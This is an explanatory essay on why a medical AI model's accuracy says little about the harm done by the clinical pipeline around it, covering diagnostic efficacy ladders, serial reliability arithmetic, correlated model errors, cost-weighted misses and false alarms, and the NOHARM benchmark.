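# Why the accuracy of an AI model says little about the harm done by the system around it

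## Model accuracy and harm at the end of a pipeline

AI developers usually test a model alone, by running it on cases with known answers and counting how often its output is right. In use, the model is one step in a process that also includes the data it receives, the people who see its output and what those people do with it. A model can score very well while the whole process fails to help people or harms them. Medical researchers have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, first for scanners and other diagnostic tests and more recently for AI, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their work.

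A pipeline is the whole ordered series of stages, technical and human, between the raw input and what finally happens to a person. For example, a 61-year-old woman has a chest X-ray because of a persistent cough. Software marks a spot on her left lung as suspicious. A radiologist agrees or disagrees with the mark and writes a report. Her doctor reads the report and orders a CT scan. If the scan shows a nodule, a surgeon takes a biopsy, and if the biopsy shows cancer, she has treatment. The final outcome is whether she is well, ill or dead some years later.

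Problems can start with the data the model receives. The X-ray may be blurred, or the patient's earlier X-rays may be stored at another hospital. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, recalls that poor data quality was one of the biggest challenges in Babytalk, a medical AI project of around 2010. Reiter also complains that papers on the medical performance of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) usually assume perfect data.

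Component accuracy is how often one part of a system, tested alone, gives the right output. For a yes-or-no test, a single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, so doctors measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test doesn't flag. To judge how far to trust a flag, a radiologist also needs the base rate, which is the share of the people tested who have the disease.

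How often an AI tool is right when it flags a disease depends heavily on how common the disease is. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for imaging at the bedside or in the field, and reported a median sensitivity of 93.6% and a median specificity of 90.6%. Suppose a tool with those figures is used to test 1,000 people. If 200 of them have the disease, the tool flags about 187 of the 200 and about 75 of the 800 healthy people, so 71% of its flags are right. If only 10 have the disease, it flags about 9 of them and about 93 healthy people, so 9% of its flags are right, and about ten healthy people go on to further tests for every real case found. A tool that never flagged anyone in that second group would be right 99% of the time but would miss all 10 people with the disease.

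End-to-end harm is injury or loss to people at the end of the pipeline, compared with what would have happened without the AI. If L stands for the loss that a person suffers, the average harm is

H = (average L with the AI in use) − (average L for the same people without it),

so that a negative H means a net benefit. The comparison does most of the work in this definition. Suppose the software misses the woman's tumour. If the radiologist working alone would have missed it too, the error has cost her nothing. If the radiologist would have spotted it, but looked less carefully because the software had left the image unmarked, the same error may cost her life. A correct output can also do harm. The nodule may be a real cancer that grows too slowly ever to make her ill, and the biopsy may collapse her lung. Every stage of the pipeline was right about what it saw, and she is still worse off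 than if nobody had looked.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the AI, so researchers compare groups of patients, preferably formed at random. Because deaths and disabilities take years to show up, researchers often use a surrogate outcome, an earlier measure that replaces the outcome that matters, such as the time it takes to report a scan. A surrogate is useful to the extent that changing it changes the later outcome, and researchers need separate evidence that it does.

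### The six-level ladder

Fineberg and colleagues proposed in 1977 that a diagnostic test be measured by its safety, technical quality, accuracy, effect on treatment and effect on the patient's health, according to a National Academies chapter on assessing diagnostic technology. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged similar criteria into a hierarchy of six levels, which researchers still use. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted the hierarchy to AI software and listed typical measures for each level. The table slightly simplifies their version. The quality-adjusted life year in its last row is a year of life weighted by the person's state of health.

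| Level | What a study at this level tries to show | Typical measures for AI software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The software works and gives consistent results | Reproducibility, error rate |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | The software, on its own, gives the right answer | Sensitivity, specificity |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Doctors diagnose differently with it | Radiologists' performance with and without AI |
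| 4. Treatment choice | Patients receive different care | Changes in treatment or follow-up examinations |
| 5. Patient outcome | Patients fare better | Survival, illness, quality of life |
| 6. Social value | The benefits are worth the cost | Cost per quality-adjusted life year |

Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. The woman's X-ray shows why it is not sufficient. The software may misclassify a sharp image. A correct flag won't change the radiologist's mind if they had already seen the spot, or if they have dismissed so many false alarms that they only glance at this one. The radiologist may become surer of the diagnosis but recommend the same CT scan they would have recommended without the flag. Surgery may happen sooner without working any better, or the woman may not turn up for the appointment.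 And an operation that does help her may cost money that would have improved health more if spent elsewhere.

A more sensitive test may also detect a different spectrum of disease from the old one, a problem that First10EM's *Evidence for Diagnostic Tests*, a physician's guide, takes from work by Lord and colleagues in 2006. Doctors know that a treatment works because it worked in patients whom the older test identified. The additional patients found by the new test may have smaller or slower disease, and the treatment may help them less, or not at all. In that case, the more sensitive test leads to more diagnoses and more treatment without a matching improvement in health.

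Van Leeuwen and colleagues saw no general answer to which level of the ladder a software product must reach. If an algorithm only makes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise make, they thought that evidence of accuracy might be enough and that outcome studies might only raise the price. This is reasonable if the later stages don't change and doctors already know what to do with the measurement. A system that succeeds at level 5 in one hospital may also fail to do so in another. For that reason, the *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, a later adaptation of the ladder, has a seventh level, "local efficacy", which covers a system's value in the place that uses it.

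### How rarely anyone measures the upper levels

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials and publications on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved up to December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only 3 devices (0.2%) had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, which the team defined to include survival, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life and daily functioning. The primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure such as workflow efficiency in 3. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and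 3 of those with trials.

Most of the weaknesses in these counts push the numbers down. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not get in full. A trial that a university began after clearance would probably have no link there, although a separate search of the medical literature by device name might have caught its results. Manufacturers may also hold unpublished studies. The team sorted trials by primary endpoint, so a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary endpoint would not count as patient-centred. One error raises the count of prospective trials, because the team's breakdown lists 4 of the 34 as retrospective. The analysis has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show whether AI devices are worse in this respect than other medical equipment.

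Even a large undercount would leave the proportion small, and other counts support the same conclusion. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. The FDA's documents reported a study design for 368 of them, and 6 of those 368 had a randomised trial. In Europe, van Leeuwen and colleagues searched for evidence on 100 radiology products on sale in 2020 and found no peer-reviewed paper for 64 of them. About two-thirds of the papers they did find concerned accuracy (level 2). Of the 20 imaging studies that Wadie and colleagues reviewed, 4 documented what clinicians did in response to the AI, and none measured patient outcomes.

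Research on language models follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 set exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients. Nineteen, about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials. Some of those trials may have used surrogate endpoints, so even fewer may have measured effects on patients' health. The team used a language model to help sort the papers, so some will be misclassified. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes a different review, of more than 500 medical AI studies, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. The two reviews' shares of studies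 using real patient data presumably differ because they drew on different sets of papers.

Chen and colleagues found that language models did better than people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and that the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. Exam scores are therefore a doubtful guide to level 2 performance on real cases, even leaving aside what doctors or patients do next.

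The shortage has ordinary causes. Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to run a new outcome trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and that a version of the software may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Outcome trials also have to be very large, because most patients would have received the same diagnosis and treatment without the AI, and any effect on the few whose care changes is averaged over everyone. According to epocrates, a medical reference service that reported on a 2026 trial of AI advice in primary care, detecting a modest improvement in outcomes in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

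In April 2026 the computer scientists Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg asked in *Nature Medicine* whether AI is actually improving healthcare. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that much of the literature tests algorithms on retrospective or tightly controlled data, and that the accuracy often achieved there does not guarantee that clinicians will adopt a tool or that it will work. They called for more randomised trials, evaluation centred on patients' outcomes and monitoring after a tool goes into use. Without an outcome trial, it is unclear how much good a device does. It may do a great deal, and the counts above cannot rule that out.

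### Two forms of the thesis

The claim that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to harm can be strong or weak. The strong version is that accuracy provides no information about harm, so someone who learns that a model's sensitivity is 95% rather than 50% has no reason to change their estimate of the harm at the end of the pipeline. The weak version is that accuracy provides some information, but nobody can work out the harm from it without knowing about the later stages.

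The strong form is hard to reconcile with the ladder, which people often cite to support it. If accuracy is necessary for benefit, then evidence that a model is inaccurate is also evidence that benefit is unlikely. A single well-run trial in which a more accurate tool led to better health because it was more accurate would also count against the strong form. Finding such a trial takes some care. Topol (2026) writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* that randomised trials have validated AI's more accurate interpretation of medical images. This is a substantial achievement, but more accurate interpretation belongs to levels 2 and 3. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, Rudzicz (2026) cites a 2024 review in which 70 of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice had positive primary endpoints, but warns that most of the trials were single-centre and that publication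 bias may have inflated the share. A positive endpoint in these trials may again be a surrogate.

The weak form is consistent with many cases in which an accurate tool helped patients, since it allows that accuracy sometimes does help. Trials in which an accurate tool changed nothing for patients support the weak form but do not establish the strong form, because the same tool might have helped in a hospital that handled its output differently. A further question is how much of the difference in harm between deployments is associated with differences in accuracy. The answer probably depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. Accuracy may matter more than anything else when one model guesses and the other is good, but the staffing of the clinic may matter more when two products score 93% and 95%.

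To disprove the weak form of the claim, someone would have to predict harm from accuracy alone, across clinics with different patients, staff and treatments. This looks impossible given the results from the tool with 93.6% sensitivity. Where the disease was rare, the tool raised about 93 false alarms per 1,000 people, and the harm to those 93 people depends on whether the next step is a second X-ray or a needle biopsy of the lung.

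## How the reliability of stages in series combines

A serial system succeeds only if every stage succeeds. To estimate how an AI tool will perform in a hospital, people often treat its pipeline as a serial system and multiply the accuracies of the stages. The product is usually much lower than any of the individual accuracies. Whether this estimate is correct depends on how the stages affect one another and on whether each accuracy measures how often its stage succeeds.

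### The product rule

Suppose that 1,000 cases enter a two-stage pipeline. The first stage succeeds on 900 of them, and the second stage succeeds on 855 of those 900. The system has succeeded on 855 cases, or 85.5%, which is the same as 900/1,000 × 855/900, or 0.90 × 0.95. The 0.95 is a conditional success rate, meaning how often a stage succeeds given what the earlier stages actually handed to it. For three stages, with A, B and C standing for success at each stage and the bar read as "given",

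P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This equation follows from the definition of conditional probability. It holds for every serial system, however strongly the stages influence each other, and extends to any number of stages. Using it requires testing the second stage on the cases that got through the first, and the third on the cases that got through both.

Developers usually have a separate figure for each component, from a separate test. They can multiply those figures if the stages are independent, which means that success at one stage makes success at another neither more nor less likely. P(B | A) is then simply P(B), and

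P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C).

The product shrinks quickly as the pipeline gets longer. If ten independent stages each succeed 95% of the time, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

| Success rate of each stage | 3 stages | 10 stages | 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

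Engineers call the product rule for independent stages Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on the German V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten V-1s reportedly all exploded on the launch pad or came down too early, in the English Channel, even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Lusser derived the rule by analysing the whole missile.

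American missile engineers were soon using the same arithmetic. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work about 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components about 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated that, for no more than 5% of missiles to fail, each component must be about 99% reliable in a missile with five components and about 99.9% reliable in one with 50.

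Carhart defined reliability as the probability that a component performs its required function under operational conditions for a specified time. A score on a set of test cases instead measures performance under test conditions. A change in conditions can make a large difference, as it did with the V-2 rocket. Carhart reported that German crews achieved a reliability of 75% or 80% in combat. When American crews fired 68 captured V-2s after the war, only 32 flights (47%) succeeded, even with help from German technical staff.

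### The mammogram calculation

A calculation of this kind attracted attention in early 2026. Claire Hast, a healthcare AI specialist, had described what may happen when a woman has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. An imaging device takes the picture, an AI documentation tool writes clinical notes, an electronic record stores them, and a diagnostic AI reads the picture together with the notes. Kwansub Yun (2026), in *From 97% Model Accuracy to 74% Clinical Reliability*, gave numbers for three of the four steps:

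0.90 (imaging) × 0.85 (documentation) × 0.97 (diagnostic AI) ≈ 0.74.

Axios reported in March 2026 that Yun's analysis suggests AI health tools become less reliable when used together. The calculation is not evidence for that, because nobody ran the three tools together. Yun describes the figures as "illustrative heuristics assuming independent error rates, not empirical measurements", and adds that they may come from different populations and that errors may not multiply so simply.

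The choice of inputs also has a large effect. Yun quotes ranges of 85–90% for imaging and 70–95% for documentation. The lowest figures give a product of 0.58 and the highest 0.83. Yun's post also has a small error in the sample audit record for a proposed software gate that would stop unreliable cases. The record lists a fourth factor, 0.95 for the clinician's interpretation, but omits it from the total of 0.742. Including it gives about 0.70.

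A more serious problem is that the three numbers measure different things. The figures for imaging and for the diagnostic AI are sensitivities, meaning the share of cancers detected, not the probability that a stage works. If 5 of 1,000 women screened have cancer, the 97% applies only to those 5, and the calculation leaves out how the AI performs on the other 995. The documentation figure measures how accurate the notes are, regardless of who has cancer, so multiplying it by the sensitivities gives a number with no clear meaning.

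A mammography machine only produces images, so the sensitivity of mammography is normally measured from radiologists' readings of them. If the 0.90 for imaging was measured this way, it already includes reading mistakes, and multiplying it by the sensitivity of an AI reader counts the reading step twice.

The 97%, on the other hand, may already be close to a conditional success rate. If the developers tested the diagnostic AI on sharp pictures with correct records, they measured how well it works when the earlier stages have succeeded, which is the kind of number used in the exact form of the product rule. But pictures and records that count as successes in a busy clinic are probably messier than those in a test set. Reiter's complaint about studies that assume perfect data applies here, and the rate in use may be well below 97%.

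### What changes without independence

Suppose the three figures were success rates for the same 1,000 women. Imaging then fails for 100 women, documentation for 150 and the diagnostic AI for 30. If no woman has more than one failure, 280 are affected and 720 get through all three stages without a failure. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the 150 women with faulty notes include all 100 with bad images and all 30 with wrong readings, so 850 get through. The chance of success at all three stages is therefore between 0.72 and 0.85, depending on how much the failures overlap.

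The general rule, with pᵢ for the success rate of stage i, is

1 − (sum of all the failure rates 1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all stages succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, proves these bounds for any chain in which later stages never mask an earlier error. The bounds can't be tightened without more information, because each can be reached. If the smallest pᵢ is 0.85, the reliability of a strictly serial system can't exceed 0.85, however the failures overlap.

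The figure for independent stages, 0.742, is near the bottom of the range. This is typical when failure rates are small, because independent failures seldom occur in the same case. In practice, failures probably overlap more often than they would by chance. A woman who cannot keep still may have a blurred picture that is also hard to read, and a rushed clinic may produce both bad pictures and bad notes. In a serial system, this overlap raises the overall success rate, because a case that fails at two stages is still only one failed case.

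When steps fail for a shared reason, the failures can also be concentrated on a few people. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes software of the same name for building automated workflows, reports a clinical pilot in which the step that creates an order in the electronic health record succeeded in 97.08% of attempts. Ten independent steps at that rate would all succeed about 74% of the time. But the paper notes that some failures come from gaps in a particular clinic's authorisation. If such gaps caused every failure and affected every step at the same clinics, about 97% of cases would get through all ten steps, and nearly all of the failures would fall on the patients of a few clinics, where every step would fail.

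*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) divides errors in self-driving cars into primary errors, which a stage makes by itself, and propagated errors, which are triggered by faulty input from an earlier stage. For instance, a poor camera image may cause the car's software to misjudge where an object is, and the car may then misjudge its own position.

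Ignoring this distinction leads to double counting. Suppose a camera fails 5% of the time, every camera failure causes a detection failure, and the detector also fails on 5% of good images. The detector's observed failure rate in traffic will then be 9.75%. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.9025 gives a success rate of 0.86 for the two stages together. The true rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, because camera failures caused more than half of the detector's failures.

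The opposite mistake occurs when a stage does well in a separate test but badly on the input it receives in use. The bounds of 0.72 and 0.85 hold only if the three success rates are the rates in use. If the diagnostic AI is right 97% of the time in a laboratory but 80% of the time in the clinic, overall success can't be more than 0.80.

Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Atlas*, measured how well the product of the stages' separate accuracies predicts which pipelines are most accurate as a whole. They used software in which one model finds documents, another sorts them by relevance, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Choosing different models and settings for each stage gave 72 versions of the simplest pipeline. They ranked the versions by the product of their stages' accuracies and compared this with a ranking by the accuracy of each complete pipeline. The rank correlation,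 which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.295. It fell to 0.186 when they added a stage that sent easy questions to a small model, and to 0.068 when they also added a loop that revised poor answers. In all three pipelines, none of the five versions with the highest products was among the five most accurate.

Gravara and colleagues explain that the same language model can answer correctly from strong evidence and fail on weak evidence. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. They therefore tested neighbouring stages in pairs, sorted each stage's output into quality bands, and recorded how often good or poor input led to good or poor output. Rankings built from these conditional rates had correlations of 0.947, 0.921 and 0.882 with the true rankings of the same three pipelines.

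The team was testing its own method against a rival, and when many versions perform about equally well, even small errors in the estimates can produce a wrong ranking. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and it supports the exact form of the product rule over the independent one. It also shows that "success" at an early stage is often a matter of degree. Two pictures may both pass a quality check even though one is much easier to read.

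Missile engineers faced a similar problem in the 1950s. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, in the journal *Operations Research*, argued that laboratory tests could not establish a missile's reliability because a missile undergoes too many stresses at once, but that a programme of test flights could give useful estimates for the whole missile.

### Recovery and harmless errors

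So far we have assumed that every failure is final, but people in hospitals often notice and correct mistakes. A radiologist may see that the notes belong to another patient, or ask for a second image because the first is blurred. If later stages correct a share r of a stage's errors, that stage's effective success rate rises from p to p + r(1 − p).

Suppose that later stages catch and correct half of the errors at each step of the mammogram chain, with a radiologist checking the diagnostic AI at the end. The three rates become 0.95, 0.925 and 0.985, and their product is about 0.87. This exceeds the upper bound of 0.85 because that bound applies only to strictly serial systems, and a system with recovery is not strictly serial. To reach 0.95, the later stages would have to correct a little over four-fifths of all errors.

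Nobody has measured the recovery rate of one-half in this example, and a recovery rate can change when the system changes. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), reporting on a study of radiologists, warned that the risk of missing a cancer may be highest when the AI reports no findings, because that can make radiologists search the image less thoroughly. The radiologists handled the AI's false alarms fairly well. A hospital that estimated its recovery rate before it had the AI might therefore overestimate how many of the AI's misses its radiologists would catch.

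Noticing an error is also easier than correcting it, and people who look for errors reject some correct results. Aksu shows how to calculate the effect of a checker that accepts or rejects finished answers. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the original ones, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are the original odds multiplied by

(share of correct answers accepted) ÷ (share of wrong answers accepted).

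If 742 of 1,000 results are correct and 258 are wrong, a checker who accepts 95% of the correct results and half of the wrong ones will accept about 705 correct and 129 wrong, so about 85% of the accepted results are right. The checker will reject the other 166, of which about 37 are correct. Whether the checking helps those 166 patients depends on what the hospital does next. It might repeat the test the same day or put them on a waiting list.

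Other errors need no correction because they never affect the result. A note that gives the wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug probably won't change how the diagnostic AI reads a mammogram. If only one in five documentation errors affects the reading, the documentation factor rises from 0.85 to 0.97 and the product from 0.74 to about 0.85. A wrong step may also lead to a right answer by chance. When a healthy woman's picture is too blurred to show a tumour, "no cancer" is still correct. Most women who have a screening mammogram are healthy, so many failures will end this way.

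### Redundancy and common causes

Designers can also make a system more reliable by adding redundancy, which means giving a stage more than one way to succeed. If one working copy is enough and the copies fail independently, n copies with success rate p all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Carhart's example was a guidance system that works 75% of the time. With a second one ready to take over, both fail 1/16 of the time (1/4 × 1/4), so reliability rises to about 94%. Carhart added that the switch between them must also be reliable. In medicine, two radiologists may read the same mammogram, and someone must then decide what to do when they disagree.

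Redundancy protects much less when one event can disable all the copies, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If both of Carhart's guidance systems share a power supply that fails on 5% of flights, overall reliability drops to 0.95 × 0.94, or 89%. Adding more guidance systems cannot raise it above 95%. Failures that coincide therefore make a redundant system less reliable, although they raise the success rate of a serial one.

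AI models are especially prone to failing together, because developers can easily run many copies of one model and because different companies train their models in similar ways. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes experiments in which ten agents running on the same language model traded predictions. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. The correlation between the errors of two agents with the same model was about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

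n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These are older models, and forecasting questions probably exaggerate the problem, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

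Researchers disagree about how to interpret such figures. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree more than independence predicts because some questions are easy and others hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and two models always get them right, while each model has an independent 50% chance on the hard ones. Each model is right 75% of the time, like Carhart's guidance systems. But they are both wrong on 1/8 of the questions, twice the 1/16 that Carhart's calculation would give, even though neither model influences the other.

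That matters more for finding out whether the models influence each other or learned the same errors than for deciding whether to buy a second model as a backup. The backup has to work on the cases where the first model fails, and if those are the hard cases, it will fail on them more often than its overall accuracy suggests.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics distrust multiplying the probabilities of stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages that must come before an event, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying, which can make almost any event look unlikely. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which makes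 about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's estimates gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied about 75%.

Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people multiply probabilities without conditioning them on success at earlier stages. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and should have better odds at the fifth. People also treat optional steps as required. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains, Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but no fight took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 1, so anyone who wants a low answer can get one by dividing the event into more stages.

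All of this applies to the mammogram calculation. Patients with good pictures may be more likely to have good notes, and the diagnostic AI may not need the notes at all. Adding stages also lowers the product. The extra factor of 0.95 in Yun's audit record takes it from 0.74 to 0.70, and dividing a hospital's work into twenty steps at 95% each would bring it down to 0.36.

The defence of multiplying is that the product is exact if every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that the probabilities in it were already conditional and that no other route to success seemed nearly as likely. He also asked for more evidence on how the method performs before anyone called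 it a fallacy. One forecaster recalled in the discussion that the best participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this defence makes the task sound easier than it is. Harms was answering a blogger who had multiplied five conditional probabilities to reach a 2.6% chance of AI catastrophe. Harms argued that calling the probabilities conditional doesn't mean someone has really imagined a world in which all the earlier stages happened. Someone who vaguely guesses a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, given survival so far, ends up with a 63% chance of disaster.

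This last example has many chances to fail rather than many conditions for success. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that a long list of ways for something to happen can make it look more likely than it is. The mammogram calculation can be described either way, because "all three stages must succeed" means the same as "any one of three failures is enough to make the whole process fail."

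Harms's objection is strong where people have to guess, as they do about elections and cryonics. It is weaker for a pipeline that handles thousands of patients a year, because the hospital can follow a sample of cases and measure what share of those that passed each stage also passed the next. It can then compare the product of these shares with the share of cases in which the whole pipeline succeeded. If the two numbers differ, the hospital has miscounted, one of the stages wasn't necessary, or someone at a later stage was correcting errors. Nobody has checked Hast and Yun's chain this way, so 0.74 is best read as an example of what could happen.

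### Failure rates and harm

Even an exact failure rate would not reveal how much harm a pipeline does. A failure may lead to a second X-ray, a month's delay or an untreated cancer. To get from failures to harm, someone has to multiply the frequency of each outcome by the loss it causes, and add the results:

average loss with the AI = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × average loss from it).

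Some patients were harmed even though every stage succeeded, such as the woman whose biopsy for a harmless cancer collapsed her lung.

Working out end-to-end harm also requires an estimate of the loss without the AI, which the mammogram calculation doesn't include. Suppose the pipeline used before the AI had the same imaging, with a success rate of 0.90, notes written by staff at 0.90 and a radiologist working alone at 0.85. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a success rate of 0.69, so the older pipeline would fail 31% of the time, compared with 26% for the AI pipeline. The AI pipeline could still do more harm if more of its failures were missed cancers and fewer were false alarms.

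## Why equally accurate models can do unequal harm

A missed cancer may kill a patient, while an unnecessary second X-ray may only waste an afternoon, but each lowers a model's accuracy by the same amount. For a yes-or-no test, adding up the losses from errors takes only two terms:

expected harm = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm).

The costs can be in any common unit, such as days of healthy life lost. For n patients, a share p of whom are ill, the formula becomes

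n × [p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm].

If a miss and a false alarm each have a weight of 1, the weighted total is the number of errors. Anyone who picks a model by its accuracy is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the two are equally bad.

### An example with 10,000 patients

Suppose a health service tests 10,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. Model A has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99. Model B has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96. The table also shows what happens with no model, assuming that nobody would then find the illness in time. In the last two rows, a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm.

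| | Model A | Model B | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 100 | 180 | 0 |
| Ill patients missed | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 98 | 392 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 95.9% | 98.0% |
| Expected harm if a miss costs 2 units | 298 | 432 | 400 |
| Expected harm if a miss costs 10 units | 1,098 | 592 | 2,000 |

Using model A is as accurate as using no model, to one decimal place. But if each miss does 10 units of harm, using A prevents nearly half of the total harm.

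Model A is more accurate than B because it raises 294 fewer false alarms, but B misses 80 fewer ill patients. B is less harmful than A if a miss does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a false alarm (294 ÷ 80). For a treatable cancer, where a false alarm leads only to a blood test, the ratio is probably far higher, which makes B much the better choice. If a miss does only twice as much harm as a false alarm, B does more harm than having no model.

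### When the clinic cannot follow up every alert

So far the example assumes that every patient with an alert gets a follow-up scan. Suppose instead that the clinic has only 200 scan slots. Model A raises 198 alerts, so the clinic can scan all of those patients and finds 100 who are ill. Model B raises 572 alerts, 180 of them for patients who are ill. If staff fill the slots at random from B's alerts, they find about 63 ill patients (200 × 180/572).

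The other 117 ill patients whom B flagged never get a scan, so they are no better off than the 20 it missed. With B, the clinic now fails to find 137 ill people and scans 137 healthy ones, compared with 100 and 98 with A. A therefore does less harm, however serious each type of error is. The clinic finds more ill patients with B than with A only if it has at least 318 scan slots.

Most models calculate a score for each patient and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold, so staff could start with the highest scores instead of choosing at random. Among the 572 patients with alerts, the clinic would find all 180 who are ill if they all scored higher than the healthy ones, and about 63 if the scores separated ill from healthy patients no better than chance. The clinic finds more ill patients with B than with A if more than 100 of B's top 200 alerts are for ill patients.

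Scanning only the top 200 has the same effect as raising B's threshold until it gives 200 alerts. At that threshold, B's sensitivity is below 0.90 and its specificity is above 0.96. A buyer can't work out the new values from those two figures and would need to see B's results at several thresholds.

A patient with a high score is also likely to be ill but may not be the one who would lose the most by waiting. A clinic might do better to scan someone with a 60% chance of a fast-growing cancer before someone with a 90% chance of a slow one. Alerts and free slots arrive day by day, so a clinic would need to simulate its queue to get realistic numbers.

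### NOHARM and the severity of errors

The formula treats every miss as equally harmful. This may be good enough for a single disease, but it is too crude for general medical advice, where one omission might be a reminder about diet and another an urgent referral. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that grades errors in medical advice by how badly they could hurt the patient. A 2026 revision added newer models and a study of doctors.

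The cases are based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient. The team chose ten consultations in each of ten specialties from a set of 4,356 and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten changes to each case that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. The benchmark therefore has 100 basic cases and 1,000 variants.

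Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, and the team merged them into 4,249 distinct options. Three doctors rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good answer should include the action, and 3 or less means it should not. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, counts as a potentially severe error if all three doctors considered the harm severe, and as a moderate error otherwise.

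In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her drugs to reduce any further reaction, then infusing the dose more slowly. The team presents Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

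The main analysis covered 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before they answer. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the model. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among the four. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. All the models did worse on the variants than on the basic cases, even though the right advice was the same.

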